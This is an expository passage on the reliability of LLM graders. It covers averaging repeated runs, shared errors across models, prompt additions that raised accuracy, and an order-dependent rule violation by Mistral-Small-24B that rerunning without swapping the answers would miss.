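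Averaging eight runs of one LLM is more like averaging eight ratings by one clinician than averaging the ratings of Goldberg's 29 clinicians. Switching between LLMs has limited benefit because LLMs given the same rubric share many of their most confident errors. But they don't make all the same choices. As Lail and Markham averaged more runs of a smaller LLM, its choices agreed more often with GPT-5.4's, but agreement levelled off at 79%. We can't tell from the data how much of the remaining disagreement was noise.

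Lail and Markham added one sentence to the grader's prompt for each type of question, such as a request to focus on whether the mathematical reasoning is valid. These instructions raised accuracy by another 2.1 points on top of the eight-run average and left the variation between runs unchanged.

Rerunning a grader can also miss an error that depends on the order of the answers. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, Mistral-Small-24B broke the rule against naming a winner in 119 pairs. When the researchers swapped the two answers, it broke the rule in 129 pairs, none of which were among the original 119. It named a winner only when the answer that won on more criteria came first. The LLM was set to choose the most likely word every time, so an engineer who reran it without swapping the answers would probably have found it almost perfectly consistent.
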